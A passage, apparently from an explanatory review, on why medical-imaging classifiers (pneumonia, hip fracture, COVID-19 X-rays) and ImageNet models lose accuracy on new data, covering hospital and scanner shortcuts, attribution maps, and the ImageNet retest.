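| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

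(The fourth column follows from the rates by the formula for p and q above.)

The balanced cohort is the control. Its network was trained with the same scanners, labelling programs and number of pneumonia cases as the others, and was tested on the same Indiana patients. If Indiana's patients or labels were enough to cause a large fall, this network's score should have fallen sharply too, but it only went from 0.739 to 0.732. The other four networks, trained on cohorts where the hospital predicted pneumonia, all did significantly worse in Indiana than on their matched test sets.

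Differences in how sick the two hospitals' patients were can't explain the higher scores, because the matched score also rose in the two NIH cohorts, from 0.739 to 0.849 in the severe version. A network that looked only for signs of disease might score better on the Mount Sinai cohorts, where sick inpatients are easy to tell from NIH's healthier patients. But most of the pneumonia cases in the NIH cohorts come from the healthier hospital, which makes pneumonia harder for such a network to detect.

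The size of the rise is also close to what sorting by hospital would produce. A network that sorted perfectly by hospital, and otherwise ranked patients as well as the balanced network, would score about 0.87 on the severe cohorts and 0.83 on the mild ones. The observed scores are slightly higher than these for Mount Sinai and slightly lower for NIH.

It is less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana. The 95% confidence intervals there overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the Mount Sinai severe network. The balanced network scored highest of the five, but it would do so one time in five if all five were equally good. The cohorts also differ in more than the strength of the cue. In the severe ones, 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases come from a single hospital, so the training data has less variety in how pneumonia looks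 and in how radiologists describe it.

### When a second hospital makes a classifier worse

An obvious remedy is to balance the pneumonia rates before pooling, and Compton and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They trained networks on one of their four collections, added a second, and measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease in each hospital. Nine diagnostic labels and every ordered pair of hospitals gave 108 comparisons. In 47 (43%), adding the second hospital lowered accuracy in the worst group, even though the test patients came from the same two hospitals as the training data.

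This could happen without a shortcut. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers a network's estimates for all patients, so it misses more sick ones. To check for a shortcut, the researchers compared which groups gained and lost accuracy. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients who would be classified correctly from their hospital alone and fell for those who would be misclassified. A general drop in the estimates would not normally produce that pattern.

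Discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease balanced the rates. This helped in 45 of the 47 cases, but the network outperformed one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those. In the 61 comparisons where pooling had not hurt, balancing made performance worse 26 times, probably because it threw data away.

The effect of adding data from a second hospital also depended on the diagnosis. The extra data nearly always improved detection of enlarged hearts but mostly worsened detection of pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to see, so a network may gain more from identifying which hospital an X-ray came from.

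### What caused the smaller drops

The original study compared scores on a matched test set with scores at an outside hospital five times, and the outside scores were significantly lower in three of those comparisons. These were the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and the pooled network tested in Indiana. The networks trained on a single hospital also scored lower in Indiana, but chance could explain those differences. With 39 pneumonia cases, the Indiana scores have a margin of error of about 0.08, so a real drop of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed.

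The comparisons between NIH and Mount Sinai used no engineered cohorts that could explain the falls in performance. Comparing two networks on the same images helps here, as with the wheat photographs in *WILDS*. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.717 on NIH's. But the network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 on NIH's images, so more than half of the Mount Sinai network's fall probably reflects harder images or noisier labels. In the other direction, the NIH network scored 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.107 below the local network. This gap is larger than the NIH network's own fall of 0.055, presumably because Mount Sinai's images were easier.

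Part of a local network's advantage might come from shortcuts within its hospital. The researchers found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Portable scans showed pneumonia in 41.1% of the inpatients and 32.8% of the emergency patients. Despite this difference, ranking patients by department alone gives an AUC of only about 0.51, because so few of them were in the emergency department. Other differences, such as whether the scanner was portable or fixed, may have been more useful.

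Labels are another possible cause. Mount Sinai's program labelled an X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so a network trained there learned a broader meaning of the word. According to the study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), the program also marked 41 of 122 test reports as pneumonia, seven of them wrongly, and missed another seven cases. Rafferty and Rajan show a report from the Boston collection that finds nothing "to suggest pneumonia" but that an automatic labeller recorded as pneumonia.

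Better labels can even make a network score higher at a new hospital than at the one it was trained on. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on NIH images and tested it on X-rays from Hanoi that five radiologists had labelled by consensus. Its average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. So AUC may stay stable at a new hospital despite a real loss in performance, because cleaner labels offset the loss. AUC may also stay stable when the decision threshold no longer works. At Stanford, the same network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it well, with an AUC above 0.82, but at the threshold chosen for NIH it caught 0.8% of patients with fluid, compared with 42.4% at NIH.

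### Matching hip patients by scanner and symptoms

Choosing the test patients differently can also break the link between a cue and a disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. Their classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, they also predicted the scanner model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Hospital variables such as these predicted fractures better than the images, with an AUC of 0.89.

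The researchers then built test sets in which these variables no longer predicted fractures. For each of the 207 fracture images in the test set, they picked the image without a fracture that was most similar on the variables they wanted to match. They did not retrain the classifier.

| Patients matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
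| All of these, plus scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last score is no better than chance, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58. Matched patients may also be harder to tell apart because people who have had a fall can have other injuries, but a classifier that could detect fractures reasonably well should still have scored above 0.5. Balancing the test set only by age and sex, as in the second row, would have made this classifier look sound.

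The classifier's design probably contributed. An existing image network reduced each X-ray to 2,048 numbers, the researchers compressed these to ten, and a logistic regression made the prediction from those ten. The compression keeps whatever varies most between images, so it was unlikely to preserve a detail as small as a thin fracture line. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers.

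Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger hip-fracture classifier from Australia, by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching. That classifier first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution. It also had about twice as many training images and a higher share of fractures. The test was less strict because there were fewer variables to match on, but a classifier that relied on scanners or departments would be unlikely to score that high. Researchers can match only on recorded variables, and the largest public X-ray collections don't include details of the scanner or the hospital's procedures.

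### Maps that point at the lungs

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) came to doubt their initial assumption that an attribution map should reveal when a network relies on a shoulder or a metal token. If it did, it could help where records are missing.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in images from NIH and Spain. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from Spain, and in the test set this pattern was reversed. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the hospital did not predict the disease. Ranking by hospital alone would have scored 0.10 on the reversed test, so the network must have relied largely on the heart. Its maps still highlighted the shoulder more than those of the network trained without the hospital cue, as one would expect from the usual account.

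The researchers then trained networks in several ways to ignore everything outside the relevant part of the image. If maps reveal shortcuts, better maps should go with better scores on the reversed test. In a pneumonia task, the cue was whether the X-ray beam entered the patient from the front or the back, and experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20 on the reversed test, so its ranking was mostly backwards. One training method raised the AUC to 0.68, but the maps overlapped slightly less with the experts' boxes. Another method produced the best overlap, but its AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

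These experiments used small training sets and very strong cues, so the relationship may be closer elsewhere. But it could plausibly fail with X-rays. If 8 by 8 pixels from the middle of the picture are enough to narrow down the hospital, a network can rely on the lung area and still use the shortcut, and a map can't separate the cue from the disease if both are in the same place.

Maps might still help a doctor catch individual mistakes at a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, then checking whether that separated the network's correct positive findings from its false alarms. In the table, 0.5 means that a measure does not separate the two at all, and "confidence" is the distance between the network's output and its threshold.

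| Hospital | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Combining the maps with measures of confidence did not help either. At NIH, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. Adding the maps to an error detector tuned at NIH therefore made it worse in Hanoi.

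## COVID-19 classifiers and the rival explanations for their drop

Both hospitals in the pneumonia study had patients with and without the disease, so a network that went only by the hospital would have made some mistakes in training. The developers of many early COVID-19 classifiers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and all other X-rays from another, so a network could go only by the source and make no such mistakes. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied what networks learn from such data. They found that their networks did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals, and tested several explanations for the drop before attributing it to shortcuts.

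### One source for each label

They built two datasets from four public collections and left out side views and X-rays of patients lying down.

| | COVID-19 positive | COVID-19 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 X-rays from figures in scientific papers and from websites | 112,120 X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center |
| Dataset II | 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals around Valencia, Spain | 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia |

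Dataset I imitates the data used for the popular classifiers of the time. The source of an X-ray predicts its label perfectly, so anything that differs between the sources also separates the classes, whether it is the lettering on the image, the cropping, the scanner or the patients' age. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve studies that compared COVID-19 patients, whose average age was over 40, with children aged one to five. A classifier could have separated these two groups by the size of the rib cage.

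DeGrave and colleagues call this near "worst-case confounding", and most of the usual remedies fail against it. Training can't give extra weight to exceptions, because Dataset I has no COVID-19 patients from the NIH. Some methods train a network to discard all information about the source, but when source and label always agree, a network that did this perfectly would also discard everything it could use to predict the disease. Janizek says in a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School that such techniques work only when the association is weaker.

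### How far performance fell

DeGrave and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network on each dataset, then tested it on new patients from the same dataset and on patients from the other. The network trained on Dataset I did very well on its matched test set but lost "half of the model's predictive performance" on Dataset II. They had expected Dataset II to be safer, because its X-rays came from one region and one research team had published them. But the network trained on it also did well on its matched test set and badly on Dataset I.

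The "half" probably refers to the part of the AUC above chance, so a fall from 1.00 to 0.75 would count as losing half. The Allen School's article says that "accuracy was reduced by half", which sounds much worse, because a classifier whose accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 50% would be no better than a coin toss if both classes were equally common.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pneumonia patients as the negative class. They cropped each X-ray to the area around the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows from the corners.

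| Source of COVID-19 X-rays | Source of pneumonia X-rays | AUC on the same sources | AUC on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanover, Germany | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region | Valencia | 0.96 | 0.63 |

They take the 0.38 as strong evidence of a shortcut because it is below chance, whereas patients who are harder to diagnose or fainter signs of disease would normally only bring the AUC closer to 0.5. However, the positive and negative X-rays in the shifted test also came from different sources. If a classifier happens to give higher outputs for images from one make of scanner, it can rank a whole source above another, whether or not it learned a shortcut in training. The same problem affects DeGrave and colleagues' shifted tests, where differences between the sources could have raised or lowered the score.

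### Three rival explanations

One rival explanation was that the network was too powerful, since earlier research had suggested that larger models are more prone to learning spurious cues. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained two simpler models, AlexNet (an older network) and a logistic regression on 1,024 features from a DenseNet-121 trained only on ordinary photos. Neither had a smaller gap. This is good evidence that a simpler model would not have solved the problem, but it does little to identify the cause. A logistic regression can also learn a shortcut, as the husky and wolf classifier did, and it would also fail if the new X-rays were harder to classify or their labels meant something else.

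Another possible explanation for the drop was that the network was learning several tasks at once. It had 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other findings, and might have learned to use one finding as a sign of another. A version with a single output generalised no better. Because this comparison changes little else, it rules out the extra outputs as the main cause more clearly than the first test rules out capacity.

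The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Researchers tend to publish X-rays that show a disease clearly, so most positive X-rays in Dataset I probably had visible signs of COVID-19. In the Spanish collection, the label came from a laboratory test, and people can test positive while their lungs look normal. A classifier that had learned the genuine signs would miss those patients. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, and the gap persisted.

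This means that patients with normal-looking lungs can't be the whole explanation. A difference in severity is still possible, because a radiologist may note a faint shadow that nobody would choose for a journal. Normally, one could check whether the cases are harder by training a second classifier on local data and comparing the two on the same images, as *WILDS* did with wheat. That doesn't work here, because a classifier trained on Dataset II can score highly on it by using that dataset's own source cue.

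### A fall to chance without a source cue

A later experiment gives reason to doubt DeGrave and colleagues' inference that a model using genuine signs of disease should generalise well. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024), Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues collected X-rays from two Spanish hospitals and three makes of machine. Half the X-rays from each machine showed COVID-19 and half showed healthy lungs, so neither the hospital nor the machine predicted the label. They trained a network on 300 X-rays from a Fujifilm machine at the first hospital and tested it on 94 X-rays from each of four combinations of hospital and machine.

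| Test X-rays | Fall in AUC from the matched test set |
|---|---|
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 0.335 |

On the General Electric X-rays, the network did no better than chance. The researchers attribute this mainly to the machine's response function, which converts detected radiation into pixel values. The function is linear on the General Electric machine and logarithmic on the other two. But the General Electric machine also has other differences in image processing, so the last step in the table combines their effects with that of the response function.

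The network could not have used the machine model as a shortcut, because all its training X-rays came from the same model. It may have learned another shortcut, since the healthy people had no symptoms and may have reached the X-ray department by a different route. With only 300 training images, it may also have learned the signs of COVID-19, but not robustly. An AUC can fall to chance at a new hospital even when the sources are balanced.

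None of DeGrave and colleagues' three tests rules out this explanation for their gap. They call spurious correlations the best remaining explanation, but the strength of that inference depends on how complete their list of alternatives is. They also examined the networks directly.

### What the maps highlighted

They made attribution maps with a method called *expected gradients*, which needs access to the network's internals. The score of pixel i in an X-ray x is

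φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Here f is the network's output, x′ is a comparison image drawn at random from the negative training X-rays, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the X-ray with the comparison image, measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel in the blend, and multiplies this by the difference in that pixel's brightness between the two images. Suppose the output depends only on one corner pixel and rises by 3 for each unit of its brightness. If that pixel's brightness is 0.9 in the X-ray and averages 0.1 in the comparison images, its score is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4, and all other pixels score zero.

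The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the networks may have used some genuine signs. The maps also often highlighted the left and right markers, and arrows that appeared only in the images taken from papers and websites. In one positive X-ray the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, and in another the only highlighted region was the diaphragm.

Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 at the edges of the image, in the diaphragm or in the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues think these regions reflect how patients stood and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back (the "projection"). *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, found that the two projections were already easy to separate in the representations of a network with no training on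 the task. A COVID-19 classifier that starts from such a network would have this cue from the beginning.

### Turning a negative X-ray into a positive one

Highlights at the edge of an X-ray don't show what about the edge matters to the classifier. To find out, the researchers trained a CycleGAN, which has two image-to-image networks. One, G, turns a negative X-ray into one that looks as if it came from the positive collection, and the other, F, does the reverse. Two further networks learn to tell generated X-rays from real ones, while G and F learn to produce X-rays that those networks classify as real.

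G could do this by producing the same convincing positive X-ray for every patient. To prevent that, training also penalises the difference between an X-ray and the result of converting it there and back:

average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

where x is a negative X-ray, y is a positive one, and the bars stand for the sum of the differences over all pixels. This encourages the networks to leave anything alone that doesn't differ between the collections.

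Converting X-rays to positive made the lungs cloudier, and converting them to negative made the lungs clearer, which is roughly what a radiologist would expect. But the conversions also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and they changed the brightness of the borders. CycleGAN learns from the images, not the classifier, so these changes show only that the differences exist in the data.

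The researchers then gave the converted X-rays to their classifiers, which reliably put them in the new class. The conversions must have changed enough of the features the classifiers used. But the conversions changed lungs, markers and borders together, so this test cannot separate genuine signs of disease from spurious ones.

### Swapping the markers

To test the effect of the markers alone, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. Pasting anything into an X-ray may affect a network's output, so as a control they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In a separate test, they moved the collarbones and shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection. They compared this with moving random patches to the same corners.

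| Change | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Odds multiplied by | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | about 1/280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | about 1,000,000 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved to the top | +6.57 | about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

(The last column follows from the published p-values, which equal (r + 1)/(n + 1) for n random patches, r of which had a larger effect.)

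These are very large effects. An increase of 13.85 in the log odds would turn odds of one in a million into roughly even odds. The two marker swaps also moved the output in opposite directions, which is expected if the marker's style matters but unlikely if pasted text just causes a general disturbance. Differences between machines can't explain the result either, because the rest of each X-ray stayed the same.

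It is less certain how often this happens. The figures for the markers come from one pair of X-rays, and the control's 1,000 samples are patches rather than patients. The small p-values therefore apply to the edited images and can't establish how many other X-rays would show as strong an effect.

The researchers checked that the problem was not limited to one network. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that developers usually publish instructions instead of trained models, and that the same instructions can produce many different models because of chance in training. He and Janizek therefore created and audited hundreds of variants. Janizek said the architecture had limited impact but changing the data had a sizable one.

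### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Testing a classifier at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops predicting the disease there. Some cues may predict it at both hospitals. For example, if more men than women have COVID-19 at both, a network that recognises a patient's sex will score better at both, and its external score will look like evidence that it recognises signs of the disease.

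DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise both sex and projection at new hospitals. They also found the same kind of difference in patient positioning in Dataset I and Dataset II, and the shoulder test had shown that positioning affected their classifiers. Half of the classifiers' performance had disappeared at the new hospitals, and part of the remaining half might depend on cues that transferred. They therefore conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of disease.

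The conclusion is plausible, but nobody measured either part. It attributes all of the lost half of the classifiers' performance to shortcuts, although unfamiliar machines and milder cases may have contributed. For the half that remained, the tests showed that the classifiers could have used sex and projection as cues, but not how much they did.

Patient numbers from another study suggest that sex, at least, is a weak cue. Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task*, tested a classifier on patients from three outside sources. In the source with the largest sex difference, men made up 54.7% of the positive patients and 44.5% of the negative ones. Ranking all men above all women there would give an AUC of ½ + ½(0.547 − 0.445), or about 0.55. In the training data, men were slightly rarer among the positive patients (49.2%)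 than among the negative ones (53.1%), so a classifier that learned this pattern would have ranked women above men, which was the wrong order for all three outside sources. Projection and positioning may be stronger cues, because staff often have to X-ray very sick patients in bed.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspect that some cues transfer. Their classifier trained on COVID-19 patients from the Valencia region correctly classified 88% of X-rays from Arkansas, while the one trained on patients from Hanover correctly classified 68%. But all the Arkansas patients had COVID-19, so a classifier could score higher just by labelling more X-rays as COVID-19.

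### Both classes from the same hospitals

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the shortcut when they collected their data. All their training X-rays were taken between March and September 2020 at Henry Ford Health, a group of five hospitals in the United States, so the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. They removed X-rays without visible abnormalities. The classifier's AUC was 0.82 on later patients from Henry Ford and between 0.79 and 0.82 on the outside sources.

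The classifier did not need much data to get most of the way. When they trained it on 100 patients, it scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on the four test sets. They fitted the curve

AUC = aNᵏ + b

where N is the number of patients and b is the level that the AUC approaches as N grows. With k between −0.21 and −0.25, each doubling of the data removes only about 15% of the remaining distance to b.

In 2023 some of the same researchers compared such a classifier with one trained on COVIDx, a popular public collection of 29,986 X-rays (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*). The table gives the AUCs.

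| Training data | Matched test set | Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Dataset II could not provide this comparison. Both classifiers were tested on the same outside patients, so harder cases can't explain why the COVIDx classifier scored 0.17 to 0.18 lower. The table also suggests that much of its fall came from an inflated starting score. If a classifier of this kind can score about 0.78 from the lungs, a little over half of the fall from 1.00 to 0.60 was the loss of an advantage that existed only on COVIDx.

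The Henry Ford result makes a shortcut less likely but doesn't exclude one that works at every hospital, such as how very sick patients are positioned. The classifier also had limited medical value. In the 2022 study, at a fixed threshold, it detected only 45% to 52% of the patients with COVID-19 and correctly cleared 91% to 95% of the others.

### Cues inside the lungs

To find out what was wrong with COVIDx, the 2023 study trained networks it calls "shortcut detectives". The researchers took 46,894 normal X-rays from a Boston hospital, split them randomly in half, and changed the contrast of one half. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, a network could learn to tell the halves apart only by contrast. They trained a second network the same way, changing sharpness instead. On the Henry Ford data, where the researchers expected no such cue, both networks scored close to 0.5 on COVID-19.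 After the researchers added the cue, the networks separated the classes perfectly.

On COVIDx, the sharpness network separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network did so with an AUC of 0.81. On the three outside collections, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Both networks are signal-blind baselines, so the result shows only that COVIDx contains sharpness and contrast cues.

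Contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, including the lungs, so cropping out the markers doesn't remove these cues. This may be why there was still a large gap with Ben Ahmed and colleagues' cropped X-rays. The area outside the lungs also contains plenty of cues. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (Antony, Kakileti and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Sadre and colleagues in which classifiers trained without the lung region were about as accurate as those trained on the lungs alone.

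Antony and colleagues also ran something close to an intervention test on image quality. They sent 6,562 X-rays through WhatsApp, which compressed some of them by as much as 95%. Several well-known classifiers gave different outputs for the original and the compressed version on a significant portion of the pairs, even though the patient was the same. This shows that the classifiers were sensitive to image quality. They would have to be sensitive to it to use it as a shortcut, but they could also be sensitive to it without using it that way.

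An audit can look careful and still miss problems of this kind. The developers of *COVID-Net CXR-2*, a classifier they introduced with an earlier version of COVIDx, used an explanation method to check which parts of the X-rays it relied on. Two radiologists reviewed selected cases and found the cues consistent with their own reading. A review like this would probably not detect a classifier's reliance on the contrast of the lungs, because the explanation would highlight the lungs.

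It is unclear whether shortcuts in these classifiers harmed any patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. There was evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed the original COVID-Net, possibly only for research.

### Medical imaging models in 2025 and 2026

Changing the architecture doesn't prevent the drop. Rafferty and Rajan trained networks with several architectures on public chest X-ray collections, and all of them did much worse on other collections. The largest falls were in the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how many of the cases a model flags are real. For networks trained on X-rays from Valencia, this area fell by more than 0.5 on collections from Stanford and Boston, whatever the architecture. The measure also depends on how common the disease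 is (random ranking scores 0.3 if 30% of patients have it and 0.05 if 5% do), so part of the fall may be unrelated to what the networks learned.

Some misleading cues remain even when one hospital collects the images for both classes. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a chest drain, because doctors had already treated the patient. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives this example and another in which networks use the cables of a heart monitor to detect partial collapse of a lung. A drain is likely to accompany a collapsed lung at every hospital, so a classifier that relies on drains can pass an external test. But it fails on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

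A classifier can also use one disease as a cue for another. *RoentMod* (2025) argues that training on many findings at once encourages this, the possibility DeGrave and colleagues tested with their single-output network. The paper introduces a generative model that edits real X-rays, and the way current multi-finding classifiers respond to the edits suggests that they may use such shortcuts. Evidence from edited images calls for some caution, because a generator may change more than the disease. When Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast detective on X-rays from a different generator, RoentGen, it distinguished them from real ones almost perfectly.

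Several newer methods try to separate the disease from the cues during training. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) do this for several cues at once by minimising the mutual information between the features for the disease and those for each cue. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and is zero if they are independent. They report that the method reduced shortcut learning on two collections of MRI scans and one of chest X-rays. Separating the disease from a cue can also remove useful information, since a patient's age, for example, may be both a shortcut and a real influence on how a disease looks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that forcing a model to ignore an attribute can remove a shortcut, suppress a legitimate difference between patients, or do both.

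The review also covers *foundation models*, large models trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. It describes PathoROB, a test of 20 such models on 99,392 small sections of tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by medical centre than by biology. The review points out that this alone doesn't prove that a cancer classifier built on one of these models would use the centre. But in PathoROB's controlled experiments, where the centre predicted the label, greater access to technical cues was associated with more errors in the final task. According to the review, the amount of adaptation is a poor guide to the risk, because the risk depends on which features the adaptation encourages a model to keep.

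Many recent models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them. *Beyond Classification* (2026) warns that such a model can give the right diagnosis while its overall summary of the image has little connection to the diseased area, and notes that few researchers have studied this in medical images. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the shortcut in the model's attention heads, the components that control which patches exchange information. It argues that earlier research showed that medical models use shortcuts but not how they compute them. If particular heads carry a shortcut, researchers could switch them off and measure the change in the diagnosis without editing the X-ray.

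## ImageNet collected again, and a drop with no known false cue

In the earlier cases, researchers found a cue that explained at least part of the fall in accuracy, such as a copyright tag or the hospital an X-ray came from. On ImageNet, researchers measured a large fall but found no such cue. The standard version of this photo collection has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and most papers use another 50,000 images as the test set.

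By 2019, researchers had compared and tuned their models on the same 50,000 ImageNet images for almost a decade. They did not train on these images, but someone who tries a hundred settings and publishes the one with the highest test score is partly selecting for luck on those images. After years of this, test scores could keep rising without the models getting better at recognising new photos, which is called *adaptive overfitting*. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second test set the same way as the first.

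### Building the same test set twice

They searched for the name of each class on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied nearly all the old test images. They mostly used photos from the year after the original collection ended, and sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might depend on a model trained on ImageNet. This produced 208,145 candidates.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then selected the pictures that showed the class from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained some of the old test pictures, so the same workers judged both old and new. For each class, the researchers drew ten new pictures with the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they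 drew four of the ten new ones from that range. They checked all 10,000 pictures by eye before running any models. The average selection frequency was 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old pictures, so the new set looked slightly easier, if anything.

Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test set, and by 3 to 15 points on a similarly rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. The table shows six of the ImageNet models.

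| Model | Old test set | New test set | Old rank | New rank | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 | 72.9% |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 | 72.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 | 67.1% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 | 62.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 | 43.0% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 | 23.5% |

(The last column is a calculation explained below.)

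### Why the ranking counts against adaptive overfitting

Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts:

- the score on the old images minus the model's true accuracy on the old source (adaptive overfitting)
- true accuracy on the old source minus true accuracy on the new source (a difference between the sources)
- true accuracy on the new source minus the score on the new images (chance)

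With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most. The first two parts can't be separated for a single model, but they should affect a series of models differently. Later models build on years of tuning with the same test images, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their scores the most. Their scores on the new images would then level off or fall, and some of the highest-ranked models would drop in the ranking.

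The models' ranking hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test set went with about 1.11 points on the new one. In a further check, the researchers held back parts of the training set in turn and retrained a network called ResNet-50 on the remaining images plus the old test set. The correct class was among its top five predictions for about 92.6% of the held-back images, compared with 92.5% of the old test images and 84.7% of the new ones under ordinary training. If reuse had made the old test images unusually easy, the network should have done worse on the held-back images than on the old test images.

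This doesn't rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. Reuse might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Testing for that would require images that ImageNet's creators had set aside at the start and kept hidden, and the researchers knew of none.

A simpler explanation is that the new images are harder for every model. Suppose each image has a difficulty and each model has a skill *s*. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Recht and colleagues show that a suitable model of the errors gives

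accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a number into a proportion using the normal curve (0 becomes 50%, and 1 becomes 84%). If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every model. The last column of the table assumes a fall of 0.34, and it matches all six new scores to within about a point. The same fall costs PNASNet 10 points and AlexNet 13.5, because the normal curve is steeper near 50%. So the slope of 1.11 doesn't have to mean that later models are more robust.

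The formula does not explain why the images should be harder. The researchers suspected that the way workers selected them was responsible. When they used only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. But the original drop was still puzzling, because they had matched the selection frequencies of the two test sets.

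### Pictures that passed by luck

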